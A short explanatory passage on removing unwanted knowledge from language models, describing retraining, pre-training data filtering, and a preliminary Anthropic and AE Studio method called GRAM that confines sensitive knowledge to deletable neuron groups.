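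If hiding the factor is not enough, the safest model is one that never learned it. If fine-tuning introduced the factor, developers need to repeat the fine-tuning with better data. If the factor is knowledge from pre-training, they can filter the pre-training data or keep the knowledge in parts of the network that they can remove later. Anthropic and AE Studio tried the second approach with GRAM, which adds groups of extra neurons to every layer and trains only the matching group on each kind of sensitive text. Deleting a group should then remove the corresponding knowledge. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.
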